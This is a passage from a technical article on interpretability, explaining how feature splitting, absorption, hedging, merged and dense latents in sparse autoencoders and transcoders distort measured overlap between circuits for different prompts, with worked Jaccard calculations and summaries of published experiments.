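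One possible explanation is that these are different kinds of splitting. Under a weak sparsity penalty, spreading a feature over several latents that fire together adds little to the loss, while a strong penalty favours combined latents that fire alone. The Gemma Scope result is the better guide for circuits in language models, since it comes from the kind of dictionary researchers use to map them.

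### What splitting does to measured overlap

Return to the two circuits of 10 latents with 8 in common and an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Suppose a researcher switches to a wider dictionary in which 4 of those 8 latents have split by context, and that the two prompts come from different contexts. Each circuit still has 10 latents. Four are common to both, four are variants for that prompt's context, and two were never shared. The overlap is now

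$$J = \frac{4}{10 + 10 - 4} = \frac{4}{16} = 0.25,$$

and Reuse@100% has halved from 0.8 to 0.4. The model is the same and so is everything it computes on the two prompts.

The Jaccard index is especially sensitive to splitting because each split removes a latent from the intersection and adds one to the union. After $t$ splits the index is $(8-t)/(12+t)$, which is 0.54 for one split, 0.43 for two and zero for eight.

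If both prompts had come from the same context, they would have activated the same variants and the overlap would still be 0.67. Splitting by context can therefore produce high overlap within each kind of prompt and low overlap between kinds. A researcher would expect the same result if the model had a separate mechanism for each kind of prompt, and adding more prompts of each kind doesn't remove the pattern.

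### The "during" and "digital" latents

The most direct evidence that splitting affects circuits is the "during" test by Ameisen and colleagues, in which no latent was active on all twelve prompts, as a general "say 'during'" latent would have been. The latents also appeared to become less general as the CLT grew, but this trend is hard to attribute to width alone. The CLTs for Haiku ranged from 300,000 to 30 million latents, and Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty along with the size, because L0 would otherwise have increased. L0 in fact fell as the CLTs grew, to 235 for the largest. Width and sparsity therefore changed together, and either could have made the latents narrower. (Li and Subramani varied dictionary size in a control with 16k and 65k latents.)

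In the acronym example, the three split "digital" latents all have positive edges to the same downstream nodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode, but a program that compares raw latents would count them separately.

These latents also differ from the idealised split in that all three are active at once. Suppose the first prompt activates three variants of one of the 8 shared features in the worked example, and the second prompt activates only one of those three. The circuits now have 12 and 10 latents, with 8 in common, so the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. If the second prompt activates a fourth variant instead, the overlap is 7/15, or 0.47. A split can therefore lower the overlap even when the two prompts share a variant.

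### Detecting splits with k-sparse probes

Chanin and colleagues found a simple split in a 16k-latent Gemma Scope SAE (L0 of 105) for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with an upper-case "L". To find such cases systematically, they used k-sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can predict a labelled property from only $k$ latents.

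They gave the model prompts that ask for a word's first letter, such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the latents active on the word itself. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. Then, for each $k$ from 1 to 15, they trained a new classifier on only the $k$ latents with the largest weights. They scored these classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that the classifier flags).

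If a single latent represents the property, giving the classifier a second one raises F1 little. For "N", F1 stayed roughly constant as $k$ increased. For "L", it jumped when $k$ went from 1 to 2, because the classifier could now use both the upper-case and the lower-case latent. Chanin and colleagues count an F1 increase of more than 0.03 as a split. They chose this threshold by inspecting examples in which splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

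Some arithmetic shows which splits the threshold would miss. Suppose the variants never fire on the wrong tokens, and the classifier flags a token whenever one of its latents fires. If its latents cover a share $r$ of the tokens with the property, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

A latent that covers 95% of the tokens already has an F1 of 0.974, so a variant that covers the other 5% can add only 0.026. If a feature is spread evenly over 100 variants, the second variant adds about 0.02. The test is therefore best at finding features that have split into a few large pieces.

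The method also needs labels, so the researcher must already have a property in mind. Labeling is easy for first letters and would be easy for "during", where the label could be whether the model's top prediction is "during". It would be much harder for an intermediate step that nobody has identified. A jump in F1 also shows only that two latents together predict the property better than one does, not whether the model treats the two cases differently.

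### When a split reflects a real difference

Bricken and colleagues suspect that the narrow latents are often the real ones. They conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, many in clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary has to cover each cluster with one broad latent. If they are right, low overlap between prompts in a large dictionary could be correct, and the higher overlap in a small one would come from merging distinct features.

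"Towards Monosemanticity" gives good evidence that the latents produced by feature splitting can differ in their effects on the model's output. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a wider dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Among the base64 latents, one activates mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent predicts digits much less strongly. This makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged two consecutive digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

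Even if the latents have different effects on the output, the model may handle "the" in only one way. The latent for "the" in machine learning text might combine an ordinary "the" feature with a topic feature, each contributing separately to the prediction. One check would be to compare the latents for "the" in two topics with the latents for "a" in the same topics. If changing the topic has the same effect for both words, the word and the topic probably contribute separately, and the two "the" latents share a feature. If the effect of the topic depends on the word, the case for distinct features is stronger.

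Differences in what activates the latents are even weaker evidence, since variants respond to different inputs by definition. The evidence is stronger if someone can state a rule for those inputs, but the lack of an obvious rule isn't decisive. Bricken and colleagues at first saw no rule for their third base64 latent, then discovered that it responds to strings that encode ordinary ASCII text.

Makelov and colleagues report a split that looks much more like an artefact. In the name task, the right name comes either first or second, but their SAEs for the queries of one mover head in GPT-2 small spread this two-valued property over ten or more latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and the sets had no clear meaning. Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and other training data, so chance in training does not fully explain the split.

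For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand with one vector for each of the position's two values. They computed each vector by averaging the head's activations over the prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. Replacing one vector with the other was enough to edit the position. Across the parts of the circuit and the properties they tested, such edits led to the same prediction as the corresponding change to the real activations more than 80% of the time. This suggests that much of what the model does with position doesn't require the finer distinctions between the split latents. Still, Makelov and colleagues don't call the SAE wrong, since a two-valued property may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that the split latents have distinct causal roles and found none.

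Comparing downstream effects requires some care with the measure. A natural choice is to remove each latent in turn, record how the output changes on every input, and compute the similarity of the two sets of changes. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, for small changes and a fixed linear map $J$ from activations to outputs, this similarity is

$$s(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k),$$

where $\rho$ measures how much the two latents fire together. Variants that never fire together have $\rho = 0$, so their similarity is zero even if they do exactly the same thing to the output whenever they are active. The second factor is the informative one for splits, because it compares what the latents do and ignores when they do it. With transcoders, researchers can also compare the two latents' virtual weights to later latents, at least for connections that don't pass through attention heads.

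An intervention would be more convincing. On a prompt where one variant is active, an experimenter could set it to zero and activate the other at the same strength. If the later latents and the output stay the same, the model does not use the distinction on that prompt.

Whether a split between latents reflects a difference in mechanism may well depend on the task. The upper-case and lower-case "L" latents should be interchangeable when the model has to name a word's first letter, but not when it has to copy the word exactly. Chanin and colleagues similarly say that either one "L" latent or two may be more useful, depending on the context.

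The "during" test shows that the latents respond to different prompts, but it doesn't compare their downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues accept that each latent might represent a different kind of context that calls for the word. For example, the model might predict "during" one way before the name of a war and another way before a medical procedure. The test doesn't show how many latents any two prompts share, so the result would be the same whether the typical latent was active on eleven of the twelve prompts or on two. It also doesn't distinguish splitting from absorption, which can keep a general latent from activating on some prompts too. Swapping the "say 'during'" latents of two prompts would help show whether those latents have the same effect, although the steps leading to them could still differ.

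## How feature absorption removes a shared latent from a circuit

Feature absorption is a form of splitting in which a general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs where its feature is present. A more specific latent fires on those inputs instead, and its direction includes both the general feature's direction and the specific feature's. Chanin and colleagues introduced the term, and their main example is a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short".

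The upper-case and lower-case "L" latents are an ordinary split. They divide a feature by a rule that a researcher can state, and the examples that activate each latent show what it responds to. With absorption, the general latent has gaps that nobody could predict from its label. Researchers often label a latent from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and those don't include the inputs where it should have fired but didn't.

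Such gaps can appear as a dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A circuit for a sentence about Lily could then lack the "female" latent that appears in a circuit for a sentence about a girl.

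### Why sparse training leaves gaps

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" with a unit vector $p$ (the parent feature) and the word "short" with a unit vector $c$ (the child feature). The vectors are orthogonal, and each feature has strength 1 when it is present. "Short" starts with S, so the child never occurs without the parent. Leaving other features aside, the activation is $p + c$ on "short" and $p$ on other S-words.

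On "short", separate latents for the two features cost 2 in the sparsity penalty, while a single latent along $p + c$ reconstructs the vector equally well for $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This is the same saving as for "the" in machine learning text, except that it doesn't require a wider dictionary. A parent and its child occur in only two combinations (the parent alone, or both), and the dictionary already has two latents. The parent latent only has to stop firing on "short", which it does if its encoder vector is $p - c$:

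$$(p-c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

Chanin and colleagues prove that even a little absorption lowers the loss. They give the parent latent the encoder vector $p - \delta c$ and the child latent the decoder vector $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the parent latent's activation is $1-\delta$ and the child latent's is 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$ for every $\delta$, but the sparsity penalty is $2 - \delta$, which falls as $\delta$ increases.

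In this proof the penalty falls to 1 rather than 1.41, because the child's decoder vector grows longer as $\delta$ rises. The standard SAE design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SAEBench*, keeps decoder vectors at a fixed length. If that length is 1, the penalty becomes

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which also falls continuously, from 2 to 1.41. Of the two terms in the loss, only reconstruction error has a direct tie to the model's behaviour, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, and absorption leaves that term unchanged.

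To confirm that hierarchy causes the problem, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. They then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 was present, keeping feature 1's overall frequency at 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along a combination of the two features. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

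Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the parent feature varied slightly from input to input, the parent latent still fired alongside the child latent, but its activation was only 0.22 when the parent feature had its usual strength of 1. At a strength of 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. In another variant, the child feature appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. Absorption was weaker in this case, with the parent latent's activation falling to 0.67 when both features were present.

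Absorption also does not depend on the particular sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues saw it in a TopK-style SAE on a similar dataset with 12 features. That design has no penalty on activations, but it limits how many latents can be active at once. Absorption leaves one more latent available within that limit, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

### The latent that skips "short"

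The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's full activations, to detect words starting with S. Latent 6510 stands out as the best match for the direction given by the probe's weights, and it classifies S-words with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" as an S-word and the model can output its first letter. Since the model has the first-letter information, the latent's failure to fire comes from the dictionary.

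Latent 1085 fires instead, responding to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 normally would.

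Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. On a prompt that asks for the first letter of "short", they set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g[l],$$

the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 changed $m$ by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

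On its own, this result could also mean that the model recognises the whole word and looks up its spelling. The experimenters therefore removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, so that it took away only the rest of the latent's contribution. The effect was no longer significant. On this prompt, the model gets the letter from the "starts with S" component of latent 1085, the same feature that latent 6510 represents elsewhere. Together the two ablations are convincing, although they cover only one word in one SAE.

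In a related experiment, they tried to change the letter the model names by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it changed the model's answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because setting a latent to zero does nothing if it was already zero.

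### Measuring absorption

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues start with k-sparse probes, which identify the main latent for each letter along with any ordinary splits. They then look for tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all these main latents are silent. For each such token, they estimate the effect of ablating every active latent. The token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The measure is

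$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the linear probe correctly identifies}} .$$

Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, to work about as well. The cosine threshold mainly saves time by excluding latents obviously unrelated to the letter.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller set trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with width and sparsity, so absorption is worst in wide dictionaries with a low L0. First-letter latents in sparser SAEs also had higher precision but lower recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed more of the right ones. Raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision, so it doesn't give a clean latent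 either. The best L0 also differs by letter, and rare letters such as Z do best at the lowest L0.

The rate probably understates absorption, since it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also can't detect absorption past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by around layer 18 attention heads have copied the first letter from the word to the last token, and ablating a latent at the word no longer affects the answer.

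SAEBench, the suite of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues built for SAEs, includes a version of the measure that works at every layer. It replaces ablation with a comparison of how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. Let $M$ be the contribution of the main latents to that direction on a given token, and $A$ the contribution of the absorbing latents. When the main latents fall short of the amount in the model's activation and other latents make up some of the difference, the token's score is

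$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

Otherwise the score is zero. If the main latent contributes 0.2 and the absorbing latents contribute 0.8, the token scores 0.8, whereas the original rate would not count it at all. However, the score doesn't measure whether the model uses what the absorbing latents contribute. With the default settings, any other latent that points even slightly towards the probe direction can also count as absorbing, so part of the score may come from chance overlap between directions.

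### What absorption does to overlap

Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to make sparse circuits harder to find, because describing a behaviour may take many more latents than a researcher would guess. They did not compare circuits, so absorption's effects on overlap are inferred from the "short" experiment.

Suppose one prompt asks for the first letter of "short" and another asks for the first letter of a different S-word. The model probably uses one mechanism for both, since the "starts with S" direction is present in both. But the first circuit contains latent 1085 and the second contains latent 6510. In the example of two circuits with 10 latents each and 8 in common, replacing one shared latent in this way lowers the overlap from 8/12 to 7/13, or from 0.67 to 0.54. An ordinary split has the same effect. If the latent for "short" was already in the circuit for another reason, the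 circuit loses the general latent without gaining a new one, and the overlap is 7/12, or 0.58.

Splitting a latent by context lowers overlap between kinds of prompt, whereas absorption affects particular words. Suppose absorption stops a general "say 'during'" latent from activating on a random 5% of prompts. It would still activate on both prompts in a pair about 90% of the time, so most pairwise comparisons would be unaffected. But it would activate on all twelve of Ameisen and colleagues' "during" prompts only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$). Reuse@80% requires a latent to appear on only 80% of the prompts, so it would nearly always count this one among the common units.

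Absorption can also make two circuits look more alike than they are. Latent 1085 combines the "starts with S" direction with other information about the word "short", probably including its meaning. A prompt that asks for the opposite of "short" might therefore activate latent 1085 too. The spelling circuit and the meaning circuit would then share a latent even though they use different features. A count of shared latents could not show this difference, but the edges of an attribution graph could, if latent 1085 connected to latents for the letter S on one prompt and to latents for size or length on the other.

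Ablating latents would be misleading in the same two ways. Removing latent 6510 should harm the spelling of many S-words but not of "short", which would wrongly suggest that the model spells "short" by a separate mechanism. Removing latent 1085 might harm both the spelling and the meaning of "short", making the two tasks appear to share a mechanism. A researcher can avoid both errors by ablating the "starts with S" direction, but that requires either labels to train a probe or an automated search that finds the gap without labels.

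### Matryoshka and other hierarchical dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, whose name comes from Russian nesting dolls, is the best-tested remedy. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m$ latents. Apart from a term that revives unused latents, the loss is the sum of their reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2 .$$

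For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary can reconstruct $p$ but not $c$, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire, the error rises to 2. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error, which it didn't do before. But this depends on the order of the latents. When a parent and its child enter at the same step, every nested dictionary contains both or neither, so absorption adds no error.

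At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch rather than the number per token. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent that fired on female words without gaps, alongside separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, which makes them prone to hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features.

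Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types, and the Matryoshka SAEs again had the best absorption scores. As width increased from 4k to 65k latents, absorption became worse for every other type, but only slightly worse for Matryoshka. However, when the model ran on reconstructed activations at L0 below 100, Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven at preserving the model's predictions, and BatchTopK ranked first. Someone who chooses a dictionary for its reconstruction will therefore tend to pass over the type with the least absorption.

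It is less clear how noisy the absorption scores are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench measures but left out absorption because it diagnoses a specific fault rather than overall quality. Matryoshka SAEs had done especially well on two of the measures that failed the audit, whose scores fell at some settings as training went on. The difference between 0.05 and 0.49 in absorption is probably too large to be noise. But most of the audited measures could not reliably separate one Matryoshka SAE from another, so small differences in absorption may not mean much either.

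Artificial data allows a more direct test, because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs had the latents that best matched the true features but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign specific latents to parents and let a child latent fire only when its parent fires, which rules out full absorption within an assigned pair. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and better reconstruction than either Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs had more absorption than TopK SAEs. However, Tree SAEs have many dead latents, which never fire. Some assigned pairs also have no clear connection in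 meaning, so finding a parent latent in a circuit doesn't guarantee that the parent feature is there.

Even when the parent latent fires, its activation may be too low. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained several types of SAE on image data and found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent latent tends to fire more weakly as the child latent fires more strongly. Matryoshka SAEs had less hard absorption, in which the parent does not fire at all, but were still susceptible to soft absorption. An SAE with a built-in hierarchy also had poorly correlated parent and child activations.

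These results are for images, but the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy model looks much the same. Partial absorption could matter for attribution graphs, where an edge's strength is the source latent's activation times a virtual weight. A parent latent that fires at 0.22 instead of 1 has edges about a fifth as strong, so pruning could remove it from one prompt's circuit and keep it in another's even though it fired on both prompts.

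## How merged latents make different mechanisms look shared

A merged latent responds to two or more distinct features, so it can fire on two prompts that share none of those features. Merging can therefore make the prompts appear to share a mechanism when they use different ones.

Suppose two circuits again have 10 latents each, but the model handles the two prompts mostly differently. With one latent per feature, the circuits share only 2 latents, so the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. A coarser dictionary might merge 6 pairs of latents, where each pair has one latent from each circuit. Both circuits would still have 10 latents, but they would now share 8. The overlap would be 8/12, or 0.67, the same as for the two largely shared mechanisms earlier, and Reuse@100% would rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

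After $m$ such merges the overlap is

$$J = \frac{2+m}{18-m},$$

which is 0.18 for one merge, 0.33 for three and 1 for eight. This is the formula for splitting run backwards. If a narrow dictionary gives an overlap of 0.67 and a wide one gives 0.11, the wide dictionary may have split 6 shared features, or the narrow one may have merged 6 pairs of distinct features. The two numbers fit both explanations equally well.

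### Too few latents, or too few labels

A dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features can't have a separate latent for every feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that one broad latent then covers a cluster of similar features, as the single base64 latent in their smallest dictionary may do. If they are right, two prompts can activate the same latent without sharing a feature.

Researchers tend to compare similar tasks, so this error is probably largest in the comparisons they care about most. Ameisen and colleagues note that a smaller CLT might reduce feature splitting but would also capture less of the model's computation.

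Researchers can also merge latents by hand when they group them into supernodes. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels by plotting each latent's activation on all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99. They found many mistakes. One latent they had labelled as detecting sums that end in 5 actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. With the wrong label, a researcher might put this latent in the same supernode as one for 7 plus 8. The problems 36+59 and 27+48 would then appear to share a step for which the model uses different latents. Few other tasks allow such a complete check, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that latents with broad labels such as "harmful request" also have more specialised roles.

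### Feature hedging

A narrow dictionary can also produce a latent that mostly tracks one feature but includes part of another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and traced it to the reconstruction error. Absorption, by contrast, comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as a dictionary widens.

Return to the parent feature $p$ and child feature $c$, which are orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose the dictionary has only one latent for the two of them. The latent reads and writes along the unit vector $\cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$, where $\theta = 0$ means that it represents the parent alone. If the parent occurs alone with probability $q_1$ and both features occur together with probability $q_2$, the expected squared error is

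$$E(\theta) = q_1 \sin^2\theta + q_2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A small tilt towards the child adds about $q_1\theta^2$ to the error on inputs with the parent alone, but removes about $2q_2\theta$ from the error on inputs with both. For a small enough $\theta$ the reduction is larger, so some mixing always lowers the total error. The best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q_2/q_1$. With $q_1 = 0.3$ and $q_2 = 0.1$, one of the cases Chanin and colleagues plotted, the best angle is about 17 degrees, and the error falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Their plots also show that a sparsity penalty does not move the minimum.

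They then trained single-latent SAEs on artificial data with two features in 50 dimensions. With $q_1 = 0.2$ and $q_2 = 0.05$, the trained latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, close to the 0.24 that the formula predicts. This latent fires at about 0.97 when only the parent is present and at 1.20 when the child is present too. A prompt with only the parent and a prompt with both share one of two features, so their feature overlap is 0.5. Their latent overlap is 1, because the latent differs only in activation strength between the two prompts, and a count of shared latents doesn't include strength.

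Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. With a weak sparsity penalty, the latent again mixed the two features when the second could occur alone but was more likely to occur with the first. Such a latent can fire weakly on a prompt that contains only the second feature, creating false overlap with prompts that contain only the first. A stronger penalty removed the mixing in this case, because the extra firing raises L0. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent gained a negative component of the second feature, and no penalty removed it. A negative component makes the latent fire less strongly when both features are present, so hedging can also cause a latent to drop out of a circuit. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned the correct features.

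In a language model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should pull the component out. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions of latent $i$'s decoder vector. The hedging degree is

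$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\| \Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of original latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the directions of the 64 new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto 64 random directions. They used decoder vectors because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder and leaves its decoder alone.

For SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree fell as width increased but never reached zero, and it was far higher at 4,096 latents and below. L0 affected it much less than width did. This is good evidence that hedging occurs in real dictionaries, but the hedging degree can't be converted directly into an error in overlap, because it measures how far decoder vectors move on average, not how often latents fire on the wrong prompts. It also misses any hedged feature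 that the 64 new latents don't pick up.

One case study added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on CSS stylesheets in HTML. Among the existing latents, one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link stylesheets, lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently also represented part of the stylesheet feature.

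Switching to a Matryoshka SAE to avoid absorption may replace an error that usually lowers overlap with one that often raises it, because the SAE's inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin and colleagues tried giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner dictionary weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each inner dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores and kept absorption low. Chanin and colleagues don't expect one setting to suit every feature.

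### "Synergy" and Michael Jordan

Some latents combine features with no obvious connection. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph for this prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found a latent that fires on "Michael Jordan" but more strongly on the word "synergy". They kept it in the Michael Jordan supernode because it shares the relevant property on that prompt.

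This is reasonable for a single graph, where the prompt shows which meaning applies. But if the researcher compares that prompt with one about corporate synergy, the latent could appear in both circuits and wrongly count as shared. Grouping latents into supernodes could correct the error if the researcher labelled the latent separately on each prompt, but not if they reused the first label.

Ameisen and colleagues also report that weak activations are often polysemantic, occurring in unrelated contexts. If a latent fires weakly on one of two prompts, a label that clearly fits its strong activations may therefore not describe what the prompts share. Ignoring weak activations would remove some false overlap, but also general latents that fire weakly because of partial absorption.

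Even strong activations can mislead when a latent's label comes from a narrow set of examples. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose public examples seemed to be specifically about making bombs. Its activation, as a percentage of the highest in those examples, was 89% on the question of how to make a bomb, 115% on a username containing "bombay", and 90% on Python code defining a class called "Bomb". The latent may represent one feature, such as the string "bomb", so it isn't necessarily merged. But someone who trusted the original label could wrongly conclude that the model processes the username as a dangerous request.

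### Latents that are active almost everywhere

A latent can also add to overlap because it fires on a large share of all text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens, independently at each token, would fire at least once in 99% of 20-token prompts. A researcher who ignores token positions could then find that latent in nearly every prompt's circuit, as long as it has enough influence there to survive pruning.

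Suppose the two circuits that share 2 of their 10 latents each gain the same 10 dense latents. The overlap rises from 2/18 (0.11) to 12/28 (0.43), although the other latents are unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues' correction for chance would barely help, since random circuits rarely contain the same few latents.

Many dense latents respond to a token's position, regardless of what the text is about. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest latents in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were always one that fires more strongly later in the context, active on about 40% of tokens, and one that fires more strongly earlier, active on about 35%. The next densest was a latent for the first token position, and another recurring latent responded to repetition.

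Latents for a prompt's format can have the same effect on overlap even if they are rare in ordinary text. The addition graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain latents for "this is a math problem", and some latents shared across prompts for the name task seem to encode the template. Ameisen and colleagues suggest studying families of prompts and leaving out latents that are present on every prompt in a family. Leaving them out would make the graphs easier to read, but it could also remove a step that all the prompts really share.

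A dense latent may also mean different things on different prompts. Sun and colleagues found pairs of these latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that seem to track whatever topics a text contains. One layer-12 pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test this, Sun and colleagues generated continuations of a text while pushing the model's activations towards one latent or the other. They then used a language model to judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the casino pair, 4% of cases were judged unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 71% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the latents' meaning depends on the text, although they could still represent an abstract property that nobody has recognised. If their meaning does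 depend on the text, two prompts could share a latent that carries information about casinos on one and healthcare on the other.

Dense latents can also hide sharing. Sun and colleagues found that they often come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, so each pair covers the two ends of one line. Two prompts at opposite ends would activate different latents even if the model used the same direction for both. This seems to be less of a problem for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Anthropic examined the ten densest latents in the 30-million-latent CLT for Haiku and found no such pairs. Six of the ten had a plausible interpretation, many related to tokenisation or grammar.

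### Connections the model never uses

A researcher could avoid the peculiarities of individual prompts by drawing one wiring diagram for all of them. The virtual weights $V_{ij}$ from latent $i$ to latent $j$ seem to provide such a diagram, at least for connections that stay in the residual stream. Two tasks would then share a mechanism if their latents used the same connections.

Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so each latent's decoder vector partly aligns with the encoder vectors of many unrelated latents. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the resulting connections interference weights and shows that they appear even when the features are known exactly. If latent $i$'s decoder vector has a dot product of 2 with latent $j$'s encoder vector, the diagram shows a strong connection, even if the two latents never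 fire together and the connection never affects the model.

Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model. One latent was for saying the name of a game, but many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 latents over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that never fired together in that sample. They treat this result as suggestive because some of these pairs might fire together on rarer text.

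Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give firmer evidence from a smaller model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer and measured how its loss changed when they removed individual virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only worsen the predictions. It connects an input token directly to an output token, so no dictionary is responsible for it. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights favoured parts of Chinese characters and did improve the predictions.

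One correction for interference is to take account of how often the two latents fire together. Ameisen and colleagues define the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) as

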